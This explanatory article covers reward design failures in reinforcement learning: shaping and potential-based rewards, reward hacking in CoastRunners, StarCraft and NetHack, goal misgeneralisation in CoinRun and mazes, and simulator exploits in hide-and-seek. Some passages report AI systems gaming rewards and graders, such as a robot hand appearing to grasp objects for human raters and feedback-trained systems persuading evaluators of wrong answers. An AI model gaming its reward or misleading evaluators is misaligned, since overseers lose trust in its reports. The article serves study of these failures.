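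How an episode ends can affect test scores even without training. *AtariBench* (2026) uses Atari games to test models that process both images and text. When tests ended at game over, prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to put avoiding hits first raised its average score from 177.9 to 195.4. The gain may be partly luck, because it is small compared with the variation between runs (in the game Phoenix, the standard deviation was about 107). The benchmark now gives every model 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if it ends early, which reduces the advantage of playing cautiously.

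### A humanoid without a height limit

Simulations of walking robots usually end the episode when the robot falls, and they detect a fall by height. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) ends the episode when the base of the robot's body is less than 60 cm above its feet. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried two rules for its humanoid, one based on the distance between head and feet and the other on the head's height above the ground. The paper lists the termination condition among several settings that affected what the robots learned.

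Dharna and colleagues explain that designers want such a cut-off because it saves computing time and makes good steps easier to recognise. A robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and then thrash on the floor, losing reward for wasted energy until the episode ends. The learning algorithm judges each action by the rewards that follow it, so the thrashing would count against the good steps. Ending the episode at the fall replaces those later losses with zero.

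In work published in 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the height limit to see what would happen. They used an algorithm that searches for many different ways of moving, and sorted these by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that zero contact was impossible because the humanoid would have to walk without using its feet. But it fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

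The height limit evidently did more than save time on failed attempts. It also ruled out every form of movement close to the ground, which the reward for moving forward did not. Removing such a limit to save a robot from needless resets may also remove part of the task's definition of walking.

The search algorithm was built to reward novelty and to cover the whole range of foot contact, so it was more likely to find the hip glide than an algorithm that optimizes only for speed. The experiment shows that the cut-off had ruled out a workable alternative, but not how often ordinary training would produce it. Keeping the cut-off also means that the robot never practices standing up after a fall, so a designer who wants that skill has to let some episodes continue on the floor.

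## Rewards for partial progress

If a designer rewards only the final goal, the agent has to reach that goal by luck before it can learn anything from the reward. This is a minor problem in the corridor, where a robot that moves at random gets to the dock before the pit in about one of eleven episodes. In harder tasks, the agent may never reach the goal. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player has to reach the bottom of a dungeon that is different in every game, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Dharna and colleagues explain that agents manage this so rarely that rewarding it alone gives them nothing to learn from. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a reward given only for winning as too hard to learn from in most small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

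Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice researchers call reward shaping. The agent gets feedback sooner and more often, so it can learn more quickly which actions helped. But the extra rewards also increase the return of some behaviours more than others.

Suppose the corridor robot receives 1 for each step closer to the dock, 0 for each step away and 10 on arrival, with γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the dock is worth about 26.5 (18.2 for the steps and 8.3 for the dock), as it was with the bonus for staying active in the previous section. Stepping between cells 0 and 1 forever is worth almost twice as much:

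1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The robot isn't penalized for stepping back, and doing so lets it earn the same point again. The best policy is to walk to cell 19, next to the dock, and step back and forth there, for a return of about 58.5. A designer watching the robot would see it take nineteen correct steps and then seem unable to take the last one. To make docking the best choice, the designer would have to raise the reward for docking from 10 to about 49.

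A bicycle did much the same in 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes from their paper, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of each lap brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned reward, and the rest of the lap was free. The exploit needed only enough open ground to turn round in. (Some later retellings have the bicycle circling the goal instead.)

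The obvious fix is to penalize lost progress. If the corridor robot loses 1 for each step away from the dock, pacing between cells 0 and 1 is worth only about 0.5, and walking to the dock is the best policy again.

### Progress rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

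F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what remains:

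total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts there. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the other term is zero. In an episode that never ends, that term shrinks towards zero as n grows, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies keep their ranking.

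The same argument applies from any state s in the middle of an episode. The remaining extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so they can't change how actions compare in the long run.

In the corridor example, the potential is the cell number, set to zero in both end cells, and the ordinary reward is 10 at the dock and zero elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the step from cell 0 to cell 1 now adds 0.99 to the reward, and the step back subtracts 1.

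| Behaviour | Return with +1 per step closer | Return with potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the dock | 26.5 | 8.3 |
| Step between cells 0 and 1 forever | 50.3 | 0 |
| Walk to cell 19, then step back and forth beside the dock | 58.5 | 0 |
| Jump into the pit | 0 | 0 |

On the last step to the dock, the potential drops from 19 to zero, so the robot loses 19 and gains 10, for a reward of −9. The deduction only takes back what the robot collected on the way, but a designer who printed out the rewards might mistake it for a bug and remove it. Docking is still the better choice, because if the robot paces beside the dock forever, its extra rewards from that point on add up to −19.

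Grześ gives an example in which final states have nonzero potentials. The agent can enter one of two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent should choose the first, but it gets more shaped reward from the second for any γ above about 0.1. Because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends, a nonzero potential in a final state acts as an extra reward for reaching it.

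Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the extra reward on the final step instead, but he found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the endings can also have unequal potentials. He also points out that a time limit can end an episode in almost any state, and that state's potential must then be zero too, but only in that episode. This assumes that the learning algorithm assigns the last state a value of zero. If the algorithm bootstraps at the time limit, the state should keep its ordinary potential, because the estimate covers the rest of the episode.

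Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Any other shaping reward will change the best policy in some environment, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. For example, the +1 for each step closer would be harmless in a corridor where the robot couldn't turn round.

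### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the ordinary reward is a bad one. Consider the robot that jumped into the pit to reduce its step costs. A potential would encourage it early on to walk towards the dock, but jumping would still be the best policy, and enough training would probably lead the robot back to it, so the designer has to correct the ordinary reward first.

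The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is V\*, the highest return the agent could expect from each state. With that potential, the best achievable value becomes zero in every state, and the agent can tell a good action from a bad one by the immediate reward alone. But a designer who knew V\* would already have more or less solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess at V\*.

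Ng and colleagues tried two such guesses on grids. In the first grid, the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, calculated by dividing the number of moves to the goal by 0.8. They also tested half that value. In the second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. The state records which flags the agent already has, so picking one up raises the potential only once. Klassen concludes from these experiments that thinking in potentials helps designers find useful progress rewards.

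A poor guess at the potential can slow learning. If the corridor's potential were highest next to the pit, an untrained robot would spend much of its early training there, although the dock would still be the best destination. The Brown slides describe this damage as limited because the best policy doesn't change. But training may stop before the agent finds that policy, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the policy it has learned by then.

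### Points that come back

The agent riding the bicycle could undo its progress and be rewarded for making it again. In some other well-known cases, the environment replaced the sources of reward the agent had used up.

The most famous example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a good score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon off the course where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than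 human players. The exploit depended on the targets reappearing and on the agent having room to circle among them.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. If the real reward were for finishing and the potential measured how far along the course the boat was, circling the lagoon would gain nothing. But OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing, so adding a potential-based reward would not have stopped the circling. The theorem helps only once someone has specified a reward for the real goal. OpenAI suggested learning from human players or human feedback instead, and thought that even a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles, but it reported no test of this.

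*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights units controlled by the game. The agents aim to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat. To make learning easier, the benchmark rewards damage to enemy health and shields, with bonuses for kills. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that recharge, so agents can keep earning reward by repeatedly damaging a Protoss enemy's shields without killing it.

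*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a battle in which agents control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger up close. A good strategy for the Stalkers is to shoot, run away and shoot again. After a little training, the agents won almost every time. Then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. They had apparently learned to keep the Zealots alive and let the Zealots' shields recover between attacks. This was the only battle in the benchmark that agents trained with this method failed to master.

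Anyone who followed only the return would have thought the agents were still improving. The exploit was also quite close to good play, since running away already gives the shields time to recharge, and the agents only had to leave the battle unfinished. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, gave Dharna and colleagues a first-hand account of the same behaviour, so the exploit doesn't seem to be a quirk of one learning method. A return above 20 can also be a sign of the problem. The benchmark scales rewards so that a battle should give at most 20 in total, but *SMAClite* (2023), a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that regeneration can push the total above that.

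NetHack's score had a related weakness. It rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon, so it is a reasonable guide to how well a person is doing. In a 2021 competition, some agents stayed on the early levels, where monsters kept appearing, and earned points by killing them without going any deeper. A person who wants to win has a reason to move on, but for an agent with almost no chance of winning, that mostly meant more danger. Staying may well have been the best way for such an agent to raise its score.

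It's harder to say what those designers should have done. They couldn't reward only winning, because the agents would have had nothing to learn from. A potential based on depth would stop an agent from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but the agent would still have to win occasionally for the ordinary reward to matter. Shaping can guide an agent towards a goal it has some chance of reaching, but these agents had very little chance of winning.

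The overturned Lego block involved no repetition. The reward for the height of the red block's bottom face was meant to indicate that the block was on top of the blue one. But when a block rests upside down, its bottom face is also about one block's height off the table, roughly where stacking would have put it. Penalizing lost progress wouldn't help, since the arm never lost any. Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing a stacked block more fully, by also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They also warn that it's easy to miss one of these conditions. An agent can exploit a missing condition only if the environment allows another way to satisfy the rest.

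### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small progress reward can be dangerous. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true might keep serving vegetables to a person who would much prefer a healthy ice cream.

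The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always try to move to the next state.

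With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20 = 50 instead of −1. A full round then earns 1,050 under the proxy, or about 10.3 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 50 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy will therefore stay there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average in this environment.

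The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the real prize. At that ratio, staying in the common state earns more reward whenever the agent needs more than 19 steps on average to leave it. Increasing M doesn't change this, because the mistaken reward grows with the prize.

The general result uses a precise definition of this mistake. Let r be the true reward, and let V\* be the value of each state, here meaning how much more than average the agent can expect to earn from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant,

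r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, there are values of M large enough and ε small enough that every policy that is best under the proxy earns the worst possible true average.

The same V\* is the ideal potential in the method of Ng and colleagues. Their method rewards the agent for the change in value as it moves, so going back cancels the reward for going forward, and standing still brings no advantage. A conflated reward gives the agent the value itself at every step it stays in a state.

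Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- some states give high reward, but the agent can't visit them often
- some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they give much less reward than average

The corridor fits fairly well, because the robot can dock only once but can stand beside the dock any number of times. However, the theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards, which will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two properties are therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a test.

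Such a reward can be designed by hand or learned from human feedback. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and software fits a reward function to their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but they may also prefer a clip because of where it seems to be heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and each clip shows a single step from a shared starting state, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. In their three-state model, this again leads to the worst outcome. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

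Something similar had already happened in Atari games in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high and they could collect it indefinitely. A little feedback might therefore not have fixed the boat. A person who sees the boat circling can rate that behaviour poorly, but feedback that favours promising positions can also create new places for agents to get stuck.

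Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward is high for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist earns the most reward by asking for short successes indefinitely. A company that saw this happen would presumably fix it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the next version might settle on a different intermediate step and need another fix.

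## What the agent and the grader can observe

The boat in the lagoon and the agents that let Protoss shields recharge misbehaved during training, so a designer who watched the recordings could have noticed the problem. An agent can also behave correctly throughout training and still learn something other than the task. This can happen when two things the designer considers distinct always appear together in the agent's data.

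### A coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

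The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had been the same behaviour, so they earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them as if it were pursuing a different goal. They would have called it a capability failure if the agent had died or got stuck. It isn't reward hacking either, because an agent that runs past the coin earns very little. The reward function was correct, and the coin was visible.

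An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the experimenters worked out how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so they probably weren't ignoring it completely. Agents did far better in the test when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and better still when more of the levels did.

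The agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But its critic, the part of the learning algorithm that estimates future return, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. A designer who looked only at those estimates would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour.

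The same team found related failures in three maze games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Line and gem | A yellow diagonal line gives the reward | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys; only opening chests gives reward | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected every key before opening the last chests |

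In the line-and-gem maze, the training rewards don't settle whether the colour or the shape matters. That depends on what the designer had in mind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers this case by defining an environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies under all the training conditions. If the goals require different policies under other conditions, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

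The failure itself is harder to define. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's behaviour look more like pursuit of a goal than like a fixed set of reactions, and that its reward in the test be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they formalise the first condition but never specify how low the reward has to be.

### How much variation is enough

In the cheese maze, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The fix that the CoinRun result might suggest, moving the coin in a few levels, may therefore not be enough in other environments.

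*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of varied levels can fail to teach an agent the goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy can give a worse result than pursuing the goal in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at an agent that disregards the goal. For example, when the cheese is out of its usual corner in 1% of levels, always going to that corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

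The 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule, because the share of levels needed differed across three simple maze tasks with a mouse. In a version of the cheese maze and a version of keys and chests, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept misgeneralising until about 10% of the levels separated the goal from the proxy. In the third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

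Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the software gives it more of those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. In the cheese task, every practical version they tried worked at a share of 1%.

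The results were worse in keys and chests, where one version underperformed ordinary random sampling. This was probably because it estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved. High returns are hard to get by luck in levels with few chests, so this estimate could easily be too low, which would understate the agent's regret. When the experimenters supplied the true best return, their most flexible version worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

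The method can't select rare levels that don't exist, but it can succeed without any at the start if the software creates them by editing other levels. It also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels, where the designer has probably checked it least. Inverse reward design, which a later section covers, drops that assumption.

Other researchers have tried to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. They then recorded which object each agent reached first in 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects. The choices were consistent enough that, by giving every object a single score for each agent, they could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

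These agents tended to favour shape over colour, whereas the agent in the line-and-gem maze had favoured colour, so designers can't assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and what they learned about the first continued to affect their choices. If the two objects shared a colour or shape, the agent valued the second object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Correcting a proxy late in training may therefore leave some of it in place.

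A designer can sometimes find the problem by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent in a grid where the goal and some lava never moved, using a readable decision tree as the policy. Reading the tree was enough to show that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the experimenters moved the goal or the lava. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' distinction, getting stuck is closer to a capability failure. Most policies are neural networks, which are much harder to read.

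### Flowers and water in Pokémon Red

In CoinRun, the data left out a difference that mattered. Another problem is that a reward may count irrelevant differences between observations. Dharna and colleagues quote an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the role-playing game Pokémon Red. A player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a badge, so Whidden added a novelty reward to encourage exploration.

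At each step, the software shrank the current screen to a small picture and compared it with the pictures it had stored. If none of them was within a set distance of the new one, the software rewarded the agent and stored the new picture. The agent should therefore have earned nothing for returning to a familiar view.

At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked around. Each new arrangement of these could count as a new screen. Suppose five characters could each stand in six places, and the water had eight frames of animation. That would give 6⁵ × 8 = 62,208 different screens without the agent going anywhere. Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, but the software measured new screens, and the agent could collect those more easily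 by waiting in town than by walking to the next one.

Whidden fixed this by raising the distance at which a screen counted as new. Water, flowers and a few characters change only part of the screen, so two views of the same spot are fairly close together. Walking into a new area changes much more of it. A threshold between those two distances still rewarded travel but not waiting, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

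This depends on a gap between the two distances. If the threshold were too high, a new cave that looked much like the last one might earn nothing, but a large animation could still get past a lower threshold. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a description such as "flowers are present" instead of pixels would avoid this exploit, but it might then find ways to keep changing the description. Researchers call the general weakness the noisy TV problem, because a screen of random static would also provide endless novelty.

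### A hand in front of the camera

The agent may have all the information it needs while the grader does not. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using a reward learned from people's choices between short clips. The people saw the scene from only one angle. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object when it wasn't.

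A flat picture doesn't directly show how far away things are, so a hand around an object can look much like a hand in front of it. Putting the hand in front is easier and needs no fine control of the fingers. The agent could learn to do this without any idea of deceiving people, as long as clips in which the hand covered the object got higher ratings. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

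Written answers can mislead in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often.

### An Oracle that wasn't there

Software graders can make the same kind of mistake. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on a NetHack task that gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. Because agents almost never got that far, the researchers added a second reward for general progress. They asked the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of game messages, such as news of an opened door or a dead monster, and fitted a reward function to its preferences.

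Agents trained on both rewards seemed to do very well. Klissarov and colleagues gave a success rate of about 30% in 2023, and Dharna and colleagues' later account puts it at 40%. But the agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to do the following:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate.
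3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like characters from elsewhere in the game, and their appearance keeps changing.
4. Stay alive until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

The task software checked whether a character near the player looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this exploit, probably because they weren't good enough at surviving. Adding the reward from Llama 2 gave agents the skills they needed, though that reward by itself mostly led to sensible play. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without really changing the meaning, the resulting agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The faulty check was the same in both cases, so good behaviour from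 one set of agents doesn't show that a grader is sound.

In another version of the task, success counted only if the player wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards succeeded less often but still did well, so part of the improvement over earlier methods was real.

The Minecraft agent with the recipe-book trick exploited a similar gap, since the reward code checked only whether an item was in the inventory. Players need a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, and then use better tools to reach better materials, so the agent couldn't continue without a real table. The researchers thought this was the main reason further training of their general model failed.

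Unlike the NetHack exploit, this one didn't give the highest reward available, because an agent that makes a real table can go on to earn rewards for later items. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that already reaches those items often enough will abandon the trick, since the later rewards it gives up are worth more than what the trick earns. The general model hadn't learned to get that far, so the immediate reward was the best option it knew.

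### States that look alike

Designers might hope to prevent such errors by writing a better reward function. Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, argues that this may be impossible if the reward depends only on what the agent observes at the moment. Several states of the world can produce the same observation. If O(s) is the observation in state s, and R(O(s)) is the reward for it, then

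O(s) = O(s′) implies R(O(s)) = R(O(s′))

Two states that produce the same camera image get the same reward, even if one is wonderful and the other is terrible. Turner imagines a wise and moral person rating every possible camera image. That person still couldn't tell whether an entirely black image is good, or whether a picture of people dying is real.

The corridor can illustrate this. Suppose the dock has a green lamp, an identical lamp stands where the pit used to be, and reaching either one ends the episode. The robot observes only whether it has reached a green lamp. The designer can choose a reward g for green and a reward c for anything else. If the robot arrives at step n, its return is

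c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹ [g − c/(1 − γ)]

The dock is 20 steps away, and the other lamp is 2 steps away. If the bracket is positive, arriving sooner is better, so the robot goes to the wrong lamp. If it is negative, the robot does best by never arriving. If it is zero, every policy is equally good. No choice of g and c therefore makes docking the single best option.

If the other lamp were 30 steps away, though, a reward of 10 for green and 0 for anything else would work. Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment, so the designer has to consider what the agent can do as well as what is rewarded. One reader described a robot that has to collect blue blocks and gets a reward for seeing blue. That reward may work if the robot can only move blocks, but not if it also has blue paint.

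The argument makes several assumptions, most of which Turner discusses. It assumes the agent can find the best policy and cares about distant rewards. A weaker agent might never discover the second lamp, just as earlier NetHack agents never discovered the hallucination. The argument also assumes the agent sees only part of the world. If the agent sees the whole state, some reward makes only good behaviour optimal, at least when there are finitely many states and nothing is random, but the designer still has to find that reward.

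The reward must also depend only on the current observation. In the corridor, giving 10 for green and subtracting 1 for each step down would be enough to make docking worth more than the other lamp, at about 8.3 against 7.9, because the reward would then depend on the robot's actions too. Turner accepts that rewards based on a very long run of observations might escape the problem, and exempts methods in which people grade whole stretches of behaviour. But the robot hand came from such a method, and grading a clip instead of a single frame doesn't help much if no frame shows how far away the hand is.

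The NetHack and Minecraft failures were easier to avoid than you would expect from Turner's argument. NetHack displays "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen while the player is hallucinating, and Minecraft keeps track of real crafting, but the reward code didn't use this available information in either case. In a simulator, a designer can often let the grader read the true state even if the agent can't, but a person judging a physical robot through one camera can't read the true state directly.

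Another reader proposed basing the reward on the agent's internal model of the world instead of its observations. An agent with an accurate model would know that a picture of a diamond isn't a diamond, so it would gain nothing by fooling its own camera. Turner replied that someone would still have to identify what counts as a diamond in that model precisely enough that the highest-scoring outcome contained real diamonds. The reader agreed that an agent could exploit small errors in the definition, but was more hopeful. Image classifiers had become somewhat harder to fool, the reader argued, and designers could steer an agent away from cases where the classification was uncertain.

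## Simulators and hardware that permit more than the designer intended

In the NetHack and Minecraft cases, the reward code counted something other than the goal. Sometimes the reward code is correct and the agent reaches the goal, but by a method the designer thought was impossible.

An agent only has to obey the rules the software enforces, and it runs up against those rules far more often than a person does. Suppose an accident in a physics simulator happens once in a million episodes. A designer who watches 1,000 episodes has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but it would happen about 380 times in 380 million episodes, which is how long one of the exploits below took to appear. If the accident brings extra reward, training makes the actions that led to it more likely, so the accident becomes more common.

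### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated playground with boxes and ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent gets a reward. After that, each hider gets 1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and each seeker gets the opposite reward. Agents get no reward for how they use the boxes or ramps.

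Dharna and colleagues write that in the first, unbounded field, hiders that ran away behind a wall always won. But the trade site Packt Hub, repeating OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that when there was no penalty for leaving, hiders ran off with a box only "in rare cases". These accounts may describe different versions of the game. Other features of the environment also affected behaviour. In tests without walls, Baker and colleagues found that single hiders facing single seekers ran away and used boxes as movable shields. When team sizes varied from one to three, agents in a field without walls went on to build shelters and use ramps.

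The designers put walls around the field and added a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The walls blocked the escape, and any agent that got past them would lose more from the penalty than the 1 it could earn for a step of successful hiding. The reward for hiding did not change, but hiders now had to stay out of sight while remaining fairly close to the seekers.

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek environment, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters. Within 10 million more, hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the field and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last strategy to emerge. But after 380 million episodes in total, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from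 the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter.

A person standing on a box can't drag it across the floor like this, because their feet push back on the box as they push the body forward. In the simulator, the move action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground, and the grab action tied the agent to the nearest object. So a seeker that grabbed the box under its feet and then moved took the box along. Each action worked as programmed, but the designers had apparently not considered that an agent might use both while standing on a box.

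The designers could have allowed the force only when an agent was on the ground. In the published runs, box surfing stayed possible, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter. This stopped the seekers from surfing only if the hiders locked the boxes in time. Teams of one or two hiders often didn't, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages in the agents' progress, but also list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid.

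Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the field. If they pushed one into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers couldn't get it back. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that this exploited the way the physics engine, MuJoCo, handles contact between objects. The walls did stop hiders from leaving, but the −10 penalty depended only on the position of agents, so it didn't apply when a ramp left the field. In a simpler version of the game, where Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for taking objects outside, hiders pulled the ramp into their own room before closing the doors.

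A penalty can also leave an unexpected strategy in place and only change how agents carry it out. In a related game, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used their head start to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in. The designers had stopped the seekers from moving on their own, but the hiders could still push them.

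This version penalized hiders for going near the outer walls once the head start was over, and the trick took about 70 billion steps of experience to appear. It took half as long without the penalty, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the trick took twice as long to appear, and the hiders kept to the middle of the field and used a long box to push the seekers from a distance. To prevent the strategy altogether, the designers would probably have had to make the waiting seekers impossible to push.

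### Handing the battle to another player

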